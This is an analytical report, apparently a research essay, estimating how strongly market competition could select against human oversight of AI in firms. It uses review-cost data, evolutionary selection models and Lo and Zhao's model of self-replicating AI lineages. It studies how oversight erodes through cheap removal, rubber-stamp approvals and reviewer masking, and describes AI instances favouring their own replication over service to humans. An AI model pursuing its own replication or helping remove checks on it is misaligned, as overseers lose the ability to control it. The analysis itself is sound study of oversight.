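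*Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024), a study of British firms from 1997 to 2021, reports that sectors where large firms have greater cost advantages have fewer firms and a bigger gap between average productivity and that of weak firms. The paper takes the bigger gap as a sign of stronger selection, and in its model high markups weaken selection. Fontanelli instead takes wide and lasting productivity gaps as evidence that markets don't select the best firms. Both readings are possible, since a gap can be wide when the average firm has a high standard to meet or when weak firms never leave. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't give a value for s.

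### A range for s

The table lists the estimates for a k of 1 percent. All except the coefficients for new firms are this report's conversions of the published results.

| Evidence | Growth lost per year (s) |
|---|---|
| Reallocation among manufacturers, if productivity grows 3% a year | 0.01 points |
| Yearly growth of manufacturers, four countries | 0.02 points |
| Long-run growth of manufacturers, four countries | 0.01 to 0.05 points |
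| New US firms, growth and closure combined | 0.04 points |
| US retail, 1977–2007 | 0.08 points |
| US high-tech manufacturing | 0.08 to 0.16 points |
| Manufacturers' one-time loss, if it recurred every year | 0.2 points |

The low estimates come from data that obscure the link between productivity and growth, and the high ones include the effects of other advantages. A reasonable range is 0.02 to 0.1 percentage points of growth a year for each 1 percent advantage in productivity, with 0.2 as a generous upper limit. The effect could also be zero, because several estimates for permanent productivity differences are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

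Most of these firms were manufacturers, and all the figures in the table predate current AI systems. Insurance, law and software may work differently. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri cite evidence that retail reallocates labor and sales about 50 percent faster than manufacturing. A market where customers can switch suppliers with a few clicks might be faster still. But productivity explained about half as much of the variation in growth among new high-tech firms as among other new firms, perhaps because their success depends more on having the right product than on making it cheaply.

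In the 0.02 to 0.1 range, oversight would have to lower a firm's productivity by 10 to 50 percent to reduce its yearly growth by the full percentage point in the running example. At the upper limit of 0.2, a 5 percent drop would be enough.

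## How much does human oversight cost a firm?

The productivity a firm loses to human oversight depends on how much of its work AI does. The loss can reach the 10 to 50 percent needed to slow the firm's growth by a full percentage point a year, though a few reviewers' salaries seem unlikely to cause a loss that large.

A firm that oversees an AI system must pay people to check the system's work, and finished work waits until someone gets to it. If the system produces more than people can check, the firm must either give up the extra output or check less carefully. Most of the measurements below concern checking time, and most come from software development.

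### The price of a review and the price of the work

The most direct comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on office work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own jobs. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the models' work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which.

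Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated costs for 220 of the tasks. An expert working without AI needed 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. Assessing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86. An attempt by GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, 474 times less than the expert's work.

They then calculated the cost of a cautious way of working. The model tries the task once, an expert reviews the result, and if it is worse than the expert's own work would be, the expert does the whole task by hand. If w is the model's win rate against human experts, the expected cost is

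model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × expert's cost

For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39 percent, this comes to 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307, which reduces the saving from 474-fold to 1.18-fold.

| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper than an expert, no review | Times cheaper, with review and redoing | Times faster, with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
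| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

With GPT-4o, review and redoing cost more than not using AI at all.

Most of the $307 pays for redoing work, and the rule for redoing is strict. Other experts who graded GPT-5's losing attempts most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and rated only about 29 percent bad or catastrophic. If the reviewer redid only those, the cost would be about $151.

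Firms have to redo less of the work that later models produce. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of comparisons, at less than 1 percent of an expert's cost before any human oversight. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5. If a review still costs $86 and running the model costs 1 percent of the expert's fee, the same formula gives a total of about $195 for GPT-5.2 and $144 for GPT-5.5. Review's share of the total rises from 28 percent with GPT-5 to 44 percent with GPT-5.2 and 60 percent with GPT-5.5. Even a model that never lost would cost about $90 with review, a quarter of the expert's price, while a firm that skipped review would pay less than $4.

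The $86 may be too high for routine use, because the graders were comparing several pieces of work and writing detailed justifications, and reviewers get faster with practice. But people this experienced probably earn more than the median wage. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time firms already spend reviewing their human employees' work, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

A supervised firm that pays $307 per task still has lower costs than firms that don't use AI, so it could gain market share as long as those firms make up most of its competition. Selection against oversight depends on how the supervised firm compares with firms that use the same AI but skip the review. Their costs are far lower, but with GPT-5 their work would also be worse than an expert's more than half the time.

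### Time spent checking AI-written code

Programmers regularly check AI output, so researchers can observe how long it takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, based on labeled screen recordings of 44 programming tasks done with AI. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot.

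Writing code has become quicker, but reviewing it apparently hasn't. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and by the second round 82 percent said they spent less time writing code. On average, developers reported spending less time on every one of six tasks except reviewing. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3 percent of frequent AI users reported no reduction in the time they spent on code review. One of them complained that coworkers save time by generating text and code that others then have to correct.

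If developers' pay makes up 30 percent of a software company's costs, and checking AI output takes 9 to 20 percent of their time, then checking accounts for about 3 to 6 percent of total costs. The cost of oversight, k, would be lower, because a company without oversight would still have to do some checking to get working programs.

These figures may also leave out part of what full oversight requires. Coding agents delete files and run commands, and those actions take effect before anyone reads the finished code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Checking the actions as carefully as the code would take more time than these developers now spend.

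### Waiting and lost output

Delay is probably the smallest of the three costs in most businesses. Larridin, a software vendor, reports that code changes made by AI agents waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to pick them up, compared with 201 minutes for other changes, a difference of about 14 hours. For a new feature that would earn money steadily for a year, a 14-hour delay would lose 0.16 percent of those earnings. But delays add up when work needs approval at many stages, and an agent that waited an extra 14 hours at each of twenty steps would finish 12 days later, which is 3 percent of a year. In a business like share trading, where a decision is worthless an hour later, a 14-hour wait would rule out human review.

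Lost output can be a much larger cost. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into the product). Ten months later, the company was close to its target, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. If the company had kept reviewers at their old workload without hiring more, it would have lost roughly half of its new total output.

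The company chose to check less. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that comments per pull request also fell by more than half across 224 organizations between early 2024 and June 2026, with or without traceable AI use.

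At He and colleagues' company, the rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat. Much of the earlier human review may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same mistakes. It may also be too early to tell, since a design flaw or a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

### How cheaper AI changes the cost

If an AI system costs $50 to run on a task and a person's review costs $5, review is 9 percent of the total. If the running cost falls to $1 and the review still costs $5, review is 83 percent. A competitor that skips the review pays ten elevenths as much per task in the first case and one sixth as much in the second.

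The effect on the whole firm depends on how much of its spending goes on such tasks. An insurer also pays for offices, salespeople and, above all, claims. The table shows review as a share of a firm's total costs, assuming that its other costs and number of tasks stay the same. This share is also the percentage by which the firm's output per dollar falls short of that of an unsupervised rival that produces the same things. The last column uses the GDPval figures, with $86 for a review and a running cost that falls from the expert's $361 to GPT-5's 76 cents. It excludes the cost of redoing any work.

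| Tasks' part of the firm's costs at the original price | $5 review, $50 to run | $5 review, $1 to run | $86 review, running cost down from $361 to $0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 19% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 43% | 68% |

In a firm where these tasks were a tenth of all costs, the fall from $50 to $1 hardly changes k, because the firm's other costs remain. In a firm that does almost nothing else, such as a translation agency or a claims-processing contractor, k rises from 8 to 43 percent. Cheaper AI therefore strengthens selection against oversight mainly in businesses where AI could do nearly all the work. A k of 43 percent might lower growth by 1 to 4 percentage points a year, although few firms in the studies behind that conversion would have had such a large handicap from a single cause.

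The number of tasks might also change. When running a task costs $1, a firm may run ten times as many, and if someone must review every one, it would need ten times as many reviewers.

The European Commission's estimate is much lower. When it proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it put the cost of human oversight at about 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year for a company using a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. That is less than 0.1 percent of yearly costs for a company that spends 10 million euros a year. At 40 euros an hour, 8,000 euros buys 200 hours of work, enough to review about 110 pieces of work at the pace of the GDPval graders. It could pay for someone to monitor a system and step in occasionally, but not to read thousands of decisions.

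So k could be anything from below 0.1 percent to well above 10 percent, depending on what the firm means by oversight and how much of its work AI does. It is reasonable to assume oversight is cheap if supervision is light or AI has a minor role in the company, but not if the company sells AI-produced work and has people read all of it.

### When checking is worth its cost

All these figures are gross costs. Checking also prevents errors, and if those errors would have cost more than the checking, k is negative and selection favors oversight.

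Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out when this is the case. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. More effort spent on checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task, though they may get it wrong too. The gain from checking one task is

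error rate × catch rate × (V × h − R) − C

where V is the difference in value between a right and a wrong result, h is the chance that the worker gets the redone task right, R is the cost of redoing it and C is the cost of checking.

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 5 percent of claims wrongly, and each wrong decision costs the firm $200. A human check costs $5 a claim and catches 80 percent of errors. Redoing a wrongly decided claim costs $30, and the reviewer gets it right nine times out of ten. Checking gains the firm 0.05 × 0.8 × (200 × 0.9 − 30) − 5, or $1 a claim. If a better model lowers the error rate to 3 percent, checking loses $1.40 a claim. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 4.2 percent.

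The price of running the AI system doesn't appear in this formula. Its fall from $50 to $1 makes review look expensive next to the task, but doesn't change whether review saves more than it costs, whereas better accuracy does. So cheap AI gives an unsupervised rival an advantage only if review was already costing more than it saved.

According to Huang and colleagues, the person doing the checking may also have different interests from the firm. If a claims handler stands to lose only the equivalent of $100 from a wrong decision, a check that costs the handler $5 brings a benefit of only $2.40, so the handler has good reason to skip it. The firm would then be paying for reviewers without getting the benefit. In their model, a small change in the worker's ability or in the AI system can abruptly move a worker from doing everything by hand to leaving everything to the AI unchecked. A better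 AI system can lower the quality of the final work if it leads people who are poor at checking to rely on it.

To illustrate their method, Huang and colleagues fit the model to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert diagnosis on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of cases, compared with 36.8 percent for the AI system alone and 39.5 percent for the clinician working with AI. Working with AI cut the time per case by about a third. In the fitted model, checking took up nine tenths of the remaining time and caught only 9 percent of the AI's errors. One clinician proves little, but the example illustrates how a firm can pay for a lot of checking and get very little protection.

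A firm may not need to check everything. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the smallest fraction of an AI system's output that people must review to reach a quality target:

(target − AI accuracy) / ((1 − AI accuracy) × catch rate)

In Azevedo's example, the AI is right 55 percent of the time and reviewers catch 65 percent of its errors, so they must review at least 85 percent of the output to reach the target of 80 percent accuracy. The insurer whose AI is right 95 percent of the time would have to review 75 percent of claims to reach 98 percent accuracy. If its AI were right 97 percent of the time, the insurer would have to review 42 percent. With the 95 percent AI, it couldn't reach 99.5 percent accuracy even by reviewing every claim.

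Azevedo also describes an effect he calls masking, in which reviewers' corrections hide how often an AI system is wrong. Suppose the system is right two thirds of the time and reviewers correct 70 percent of its mistakes. Customers then see work that is right 90 percent of the time. A manager who looks only at this final result could easily conclude that the system is good enough to run without reviewers.

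Direct evidence that checking prevents errors is weaker than the evidence on its cost. In a survey of 116 people, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that those who read AI-generated code more carefully were less likely to report often accepting code that later turned out to have a bug (a correlation of −0.53). Both habits were self-reported, and careful readers may also be better programmers.

### Protection against rare, large losses

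A few errors cost far more than the rest. In GDPval, the experts marked about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic if used in real life, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. These attempts made up about 1.8 percent of all tasks. If an $86 review always caught them, preventing one would cost about $4,700, so reviewing every task would pay for itself if a catastrophic error cost the firm more than that. GPT-5.5 loses less often, so if 3 percent of its losses were also catastrophic, preventing one would cost about $19,000.

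In the extreme case, an error threatens the firm itself. Suppose that oversight lowers a firm's growth by 1 percentage point a year, as in the standing example, but also cuts the yearly chance of a disaster that halves the firm from 3 to 1 percent. A firm that loses half its size has to double to recover, so we measure a single firm's long-run growth by the average logarithm of its yearly growth factor. The logarithm of one half is −0.693, so reducing the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points adds 0.02 × 0.693, or about 1.4 percentage points a year, to long-run growth. After subtracting the cost of oversight, the firm grows about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than it would without oversight.

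Oversight has this 0.4 percent advantage if each disaster strikes all firms of one type together, but the advantage disappears if the market has many firms and disasters strike them one at a time. In that case, the oversight share depends on average growth across firms. Firms without oversight lose 3 percent × 0.5, or 1.5 percent a year, to disasters. Firms with oversight also lose 1.5 percent, with 0.5 percent going to disasters and 1 percent to the cost of reviewers, so neither group gains on the other.

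But the example may overstate how much oversight slows growth, because it subtracts the full 1 percent from growth. If oversight lowered productivity by 1 percent, growth would probably fall by only 0.02 to 0.1 percentage points. A disaster that drives away half of a firm's customers, by contrast, shrinks the firm directly, so reviewers would be worth their cost even if they prevented only one such disaster in every 500 to 2,500 years of a firm's operation. This seems the strongest reason to doubt that selection works against oversight at all, at least in industries where a single AI failure could drive away half of a firm's customers. The argument is much weaker if the disaster only leads to a fine that the owners can pay without shrinking the business.

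### Why the protection is slow to show

A firm pays its reviewers every month, but the disasters they prevent are rare. A firm without oversight that faces a 3 percent yearly risk of disaster has a 74 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. If it does, it will have grown a percentage point a year faster than its supervised rival, and anyone comparing the two would conclude that the reviewers were a waste of money.

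If disasters are the only source of luck, the supervised firm in the example has about a 24 percent chance of being larger after ten years than an unsupervised firm that started at the same size. That chance rises to about 50 percent after thirty years and 66 percent after sixty. Selection for oversight can be as slow as selection against it. If disasters always struck all firms of one type at once, oversight's 0.4 percent advantage would take almost 580 years on average to raise its share from 50 to 90 percent.

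Quiet years can also mislead managers. In an extension of their model, Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy hand over more work to it than they should, and that the quality of the results suffers more often. Managers whose firm has gone ten years without a disaster could similarly underestimate its risk.

Liability insurance could make the benefit of oversight visible sooner. An insurer that set each firm's premium at exactly its expected loss would charge 1.5 percent of the firm's value a year without oversight and 0.5 percent with it. If the insurer added 30 percent for expenses and profit, the difference would be 1.3 percent, and the supervised firm would be better off every year instead of once in a generation. Customers who paid more for reviewed work would have a similar effect. Either way, someone outside the firm would have to be able to tell whether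 its reviewers read what they approve, which is hard if most approvals come without a comment.

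## Do firms pass on their practices faithfully enough for selection to accumulate?

The 437-year figure in the standing example assumes that no firm ever changes its practice. Every insurer that starts with reviewers keeps them until it closes, through dozens of chief executives and probably several mergers. Real firms are less consistent, and if they often drop oversight and take it up again for reasons of their own, growth differences from thirty years ago will have little effect on which firms have reviewers today.

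Firms probably retain their practices well enough for selection to change the oversight share slightly each year, but not well enough for those small changes to accumulate over centuries.

### The case that corporations don't evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, used the Price equation to argue that companies don't evolve as species do. He was answering a prediction that natural selection would continue wherever competitors with limited resources pass on their characteristics. He objected that the prediction left out how much selection there would be.

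His own list of requirements is longer. Entities must replicate, and they must vary substantially in both their characteristics and how much they reproduce. The link between characteristics and reproduction must persist. Descendants must closely resemble even distant ancestors, and new individuals must frequently make up a significant part of the breeding population. If all of this holds through many iterations, selection can accumulate enough to build complex adaptations.

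Corporations compete, vary and sometimes die, but Yudkowsky doubts that they inherit much. A company's character depends heavily on its top officers, and a chief executive can't split in two when the company spins off a division. If a company's great-great-grandchildren don't much resemble it, he argues, selection can't accumulate for more than about four generations. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. Corporations have also had few generations. Even if they copied themselves perfectly, he writes, they would be "at most ten generations into the RNA World", an early stage in the history of life.

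Ten is very few compared with the 768 generations that he says a gene with a 3 percent advantage needs to spread. That figure comes from Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), which gives the formula

generations to spread = 2 ln(N) / s

where N is the size of the population, here 100,000. This is the same log-odds arithmetic as in the standing example. A gene that starts in one individual has odds of about 1/N, and when all but one individual have it, the odds are about N. The log-odds therefore rise by 2 ln(N), at a rate of about s per generation. The number is large partly because the gene starts so rare. With the same 3 percent difference, the oversight share would fall from 90 to 10 percent in 144 rounds.

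A round of selection is also much shorter for a growing firm than for a species that has to replace its members. A firm that grows 3 percent faster than its rivals gains market share every year, whether or not any firm closes. Yudkowsky instead counts a generation as the time it takes to create as many new members as the population contains. About 6.5 percent of the new American firms in the survey described earlier closed each year. If new firms replaced them at the same rate, a generation would take about 15 years, and 768 generations would take almost 12,000 years.

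The essayist Gwern argues similarly in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that companies vary and undergo selection but don't replicate. If they did, the most efficient company of fifty years ago would have filled every industry with copies of itself, and still more efficient mutants would have replaced those. Instead, large differences in efficiency persist for decades. A spun-off division may lack whatever made its parent successful, and an acquired company tends to keep its old character. A company may not even replicate itself over time, as it grows sluggish and its founders leave.

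The persistent productivity gaps that Dosi and colleagues measured fit this account. They also fit the simpler explanation that productive firms don't grow much faster than less productive ones. In that case, the gaps would persist even if every firm passed on its practices perfectly.

### What a growing firm copies

Yudkowsky accepts that markets select firms. Incompetent companies go bankrupt, he writes, so the companies we see are more likely to have features that contribute to competence. He compares this with the night sky, where long-lived stars are overrepresented because the others have burned out. A star's longevity doesn't make future stars last longer, so longevity doesn't accumulate over generations of stars.

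The comparison works for closures but less well for growth. When an insurer that uses human reviewers opens a second claims office, it usually sends experienced staff, uses the same software and trains new reviewers from the same manual, so the practice spreads as the firm grows.

In 1982, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described a firm's routines as its genes. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) defines a routine as a disposition of an organized group to respond to particular cues with a particular sequence of actions. At an insurer, for example, a claim arrives, the AI system proposes a decision, and a reviewer opens the file before anyone writes to the customer. Because a routine is a disposition, it still exists when nobody is working. Replacement reviewers learn it from colleagues, so it can outlast everyone who first performed it.

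Hodgson and Knudsen treat the firm as the *interactor* for its routines, as an organism is for its genes. The firm interacts with its environment as a single unit, and how it fares determines how many copies of its routines there will be. If the firm fails, most of its routines disappear with it. If it prospers, it copies them as it expands, and other firms may copy them too.

Selection through closures doesn't require firms to copy anything, as long as the survivors stay much as they were. Hodgson and Knudsen compare this to choosing apples from a fruit stall.

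Hodgson and Knudsen consider routines much less durable than genes and much less accurately copied, and they treat it as an empirical question whether replication in an economy is good enough for selection to work. Acquisitions can disrupt replication because buyers often replace the culture of a small company they acquire, and teams and routines rarely survive a merger intact.

Even small errors in how firms pass on their practices could reduce oversight more than selection does. Suppose insurers with reviewers grow by a tenth in a year, but set up human review for only nine tenths of their new business. At the end of the year, about 0.9 percent of their total business is unreviewed. If they hold half the market, that lowers the reviewed share of the market by about 0.45 points, nearly twice the 0.25 points that selection removes in the standing example. In the Price equation, this loss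 belongs to the transmission term because it happens inside firms.

Firms have one advantage over genes. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* observes that a gene must spread by its own reproduction, without "stock markets or banks or imitators", whereas an entrepreneur with high returns can attract other people's money. This money can raise s by letting a profitable firm expand faster than its earnings alone would allow. But the growth responses measured in real markets should already include this effect, and they are still small.

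### Oversight is easier to remove than to build

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post accepted that his conditions may be necessary for selection to build complex structures, but pointed out that selection can have important results without building any. In the commenter's example, tiny self-copying machines contain a circuit that shuts off replication. A mutation that breaks the circuit in one machine needs only one step of selection to spread, because that machine's descendants multiply without limit.

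A firm can remove human oversight by deleting an approval step from its software, perhaps in an afternoon. Rivals can benefit from the same change without first inheriting a long series of improvements. So selection could be strong enough to remove a simple safeguard even though companies don't evolve complex adaptations.

Yudkowsky measures selection in bits, each of which settles one yes-or-no question. A complex feature of a company may take hundreds of bits to specify, and he thinks nearly all of them come from human intelligence and only a handful from bankruptcy. Whether a firm keeps reviewers is a single yes-or-no question, so the few bits from bankruptcy could be enough to settle it.

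Gwern notes that a bankruptcy gives one bit of feedback on millions or billions of decisions. The company may have failed because it hired the wrong accountant, chose the wrong city or met a new regulation at a bad time. If oversight changed its chances only slightly, meaning the selection coefficient is small, its failure is weak evidence about oversight. A one-step change doesn't have to wait for further adaptations, but it can still take centuries.

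Restoring effective oversight is harder than removing it. A firm needs people who understand the work, tools that show them what the AI system has done, and managers willing to let them stop the system. Market selection could therefore remove oversight more easily than it could produce it.

### What happens when firms sometimes switch

Suppose that in the standing example 2 percent of firms with oversight drop it each year and 2 percent of firms without it adopt it, for reasons unrelated to growth, such as a new chief executive or a change of software. Inheritance is then quite faithful from one year to the next, since 98 percent of firms keep their practice, but over 437 years only about one surviving firm in 7,000 would keep its original practice without a break.

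With switching at rate m in each direction, the yearly change in the oversight share is approximately

−s p(1 − p) + m(1 − 2p)

The first part is selection. The second is positive whenever oversight has less than half the market, because more market share can then switch to it than away from it. The two parts cancel when p is about 44 percent. At that point, firms with 0.88 percent of the market drop oversight in a year and firms with 1.12 percent adopt it. The net gain of 0.24 points roughly offsets the loss to selection, so oversight settles at about 44 percent of the market instead of disappearing.

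Yudkowsky's point about distant descendants gives nearly the same answer. Among firms that have oversight today, 98 percent will have it next year, and in the long run about half will. The excess over half shrinks by 4 percent a year, from 50 points now to 48 next year. The effect of any one year's selection fades at the same rate, so selection never accumulates to more than about 1/0.04, or 25, years' worth. At 0.25 points a year, that is 6.25 points, which takes the share from 50 to just under 44 percent. About half of that fall happens in the first 17 years.

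The table shows where the oversight share settles for other values.

| Firms switching each way per year | s = 0.1% | s = 1% | s = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 48% | 29% | 9% |
| 2% | 49% | 44% | 26% |

Geneticists call this a *mutation–selection balance*. Gwern applies the idea to human cultures, where he thinks beliefs change so quickly that selection mostly just removes recent mutations. For firms, the result depends on the ratio of m to s. Given the growth responses estimated earlier, a practice that costs 1 percent of productivity has an s of 0.02 to 0.1 percent. Selection that weak can't push oversight far below half the market, even if only one firm in a thousand switches in each direction per year.

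Switching also prevents drift from permanently eliminating a practice. In the market of five insurers, oversight might disappear after a run of bad luck, but it would return as soon as one of the remaining firms adopted it.

The equal rates are a convenient assumption, however, and they strongly affect the result by pulling the market toward an even split. Since oversight is easier to remove than to build, firms might drop it more often than they adopt it. If 2 percent of firms with oversight drop it each year but only 0.5 percent of the others adopt it, the share with oversight settles at 15 percent. Without selection it would settle at 20 percent, so selection lowers it by only 5 points. With the two rates reversed, the share settles at 72 percent with selection and 80 percent without it.

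Unfaithful inheritance therefore weakens selection without necessarily protecting oversight. It hands the outcome to whatever makes managers switch.

### What exact copying changes

Software removes much of the copying problem. Gwern notes that a company can run a program such as the game-playing system AlphaZero on as many machines as it likes, and every copy performs as well as the original. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) extends this to whole companies. If all the workers and managers were AI systems, a company could copy, merge and scale them in ways impossible with people. Patel is only 25 percent confident in his description of such firms.

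Firms can copy automated work more exactly than work that relies on human oversight. A firm without reviewers could open a new branch by starting more copies of its software, and the branch would work exactly like the old one. A firm with reviewers could copy the software's approval step just as exactly, but it would also have to find people to do the approving, who might be less experienced than the original reviewers or have twice as many cases to read. In that case, the software would record the same approvals even though the human review had weakened.

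Even a practice that branches copy perfectly from one another may change often from year to year, because a company can change a setting across ten thousand copies at once. In the switching model, only a lower m would give selection more time to accumulate.

AI could also shorten the rounds of selection. At an s of 1 percent per round, the fall from 90 to 10 percent takes 437 rounds, however long each one lasts.

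| Time between rounds | Fall from 90% to 10% at s = 1% per round | Loss relative to rivals over a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 437 years | 1% |
| Three months | 109 years | 3.9% |
| One month | 36 years | 11% |
| One week | 8.4 years | 41% |
| One day | 1.2 years | 97% |

As the last column shows, replacing software every week makes selection fifty times faster only if each weekly round changes firms' relative sizes as much as a yearly round would. If firms with oversight lose 1 percent of their size relative to rivals each week, they lose 41 percent in a year. If they lose only 1 percent a year, the weekly loss is about 0.02 percent and the decline still takes 437 years.

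That could happen inside a company or on an online marketplace. Suppose a program divides work among AI agents, some of which wait for a person's approval before acting. Each week the program shifts work toward the faster agents, so the workload of those that wait falls 1 percent relative to that of the others. Most of the work could move from supervised to unsupervised agents within a decade. But if one company owns all the agents, its market share need not change.

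### Lo and Zhao's model of AI lineages

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a population of AI systems. Each individual is an *AI instance*, a fixed amount of computing power sufficient to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a *lineage*. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they assume lasts three months to a year. Designers determine how faithfully a lineage passes on its policy, so Lo and Zhao can assume the accurate inheritance that Yudkowsky found missing in corporations.

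In each generation, an instance either spends all its resources on its own replication or spends a fraction c of them on a service to humans. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits every instance of a lineage at once. People then restore some instances and may favor the aligned ones.

Selection can preserve alignment in this model because alignment works as insurance. Suppose that after a shock people restore every aligned instance and no others, that they offer no other rewards, and that AI systems can't restore themselves. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run takes the aligned action with probability p/c, where p is the chance of a shock in each generation (not the oversight share) and c is the cost of alignment. If the chance of a shock is 5 percent and alignment costs 10 percent, that probability is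 one half. A lineage that never took the aligned action would die out in the first shock. As AI systems become able to restore themselves, the advantage of alignment shrinks and can disappear.

Lo and Zhao also ask how quickly selection reaches the favored policy. If the better type starts at z times the size of a rival type, where z is less than 1, the expected number of generations before it catches up is at least

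ln(1/z) / difference in growth rates

The growth rates are long-run averages of logarithms. If they differ by 1 percent per generation and the better type starts at one ninth of its rival's size, the bound is 220 generations. This is essentially the standing example's 219 years, with the direction reversed and generations in place of years. If each generation is a cycle of three months to a year, the bound is 55 to 220 years.

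Their simulations take longer. They start with 101 types, from fully self-directed to fully aligned, let human penalties and rewards favor alignment for 40 generations, and then remove both. In the three reported cases, the average aligned share should eventually settle at 20, 38 or 48 percent, but it averages at least 87 percent over the first 50 generations. The median time to come within 5 points of the favored policy ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year.

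Selection looks much faster in another case from the same paper. If people don't favor aligned instances at all, alignment lowers fitness by 5 percent, and shocks are rare, then the fully aligned type shrinks by about 5 percent per generation relative to the fully self-directed type. After 50 generations, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 0.077, times its starting value. If the two types began in equal numbers, the aligned type would then make up about 7 percent of their total.

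The two results are compatible. The fast result compares opposite extremes, with a constant 5 percent gap between them. In the last stage of adjustment in the simulations, the competing policies are all close to the best mixture and grow at nearly the same rate, so selection is slow.

These rates are for lineages of AI systems, not for firms. An insurer that employs reviewers can still use the fastest-spreading model on the market. An AI system could also be aligned, in the sense of helping people, without anyone checking its decisions. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that human organizations may mediate selection in ways their model leaves out, and they describe its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts.

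The model also subtracts the cost of alignment directly from replication, so a 5 percent cost slows replication by 5 percent. Firms in real markets seem to lose much less growth. Given the growth responses found earlier, a 5 percent loss of productivity would give an s of 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year. After 50 years, firms with oversight would still be 78 to 95 percent of their original size relative to their rivals, compared with 7.7 percent in Lo and Zhao's example.

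An appendix to the paper models a case closer to oversight. People can keep the ability to manage without AI, but they reproduce less if they do, and only those who keep it reproduce when AI systems fail. If a failure has a 10 percent chance in each human generation and independence reduces reproduction by 30 percent, selection favors keeping independence with a probability of one third. As failures become rarer, selection preserves less independence, and people have less power to restrict AI systems. The argument for keeping reviewers as protection against rare disasters is similar. But this selection acts through human births, over generations of 25 to 30 years, so the model can't be used to estimate how fast selection acts in a market.

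### Whether AI development is Darwinian enough

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that the accurate copying of software makes AI development a good example of natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine* they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which populations that meet Lewontin's three conditions, the minimum for natural selection, can still be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in traits, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident.

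One of their marginal cases is a population whose members grow at different rates but have no clearly defined reproduction, such as a set of empires. Firms fit this description well. The Price equation shows that selection among them can still change the oversight share, but this kind of selection is less suited to building anything complicated.

AI systems depart from the standard case for other reasons. Developers borrow improvements from one another, so a new model may owe as much to a competitor's work as to its own predecessor. Biologists call this *horizontal transmission*, and Boudry and Friederich argue that it weakens natural selection by mixing the lines of descent. Developers also make large, planned changes rather than accumulating small, accidental ones. Most importantly, people partly understand what they are building and choose which versions to keep.

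The borrowing makes Lo and Zhao's numbers harder to apply. If lineages regularly adopt each other's policies, a 5 percent difference in replication won't compound undisturbed for 50 generations. The policy with the advantage could spread more slowly than the model implies, or much faster if every developer copies it within a year.

Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI systems to domesticated animals, whose breeders control their reproduction. People decided what to build and release after GPT-4, which didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. People can select AI systems for obedience, as breeders often have with dogs, but domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems to be lethal.

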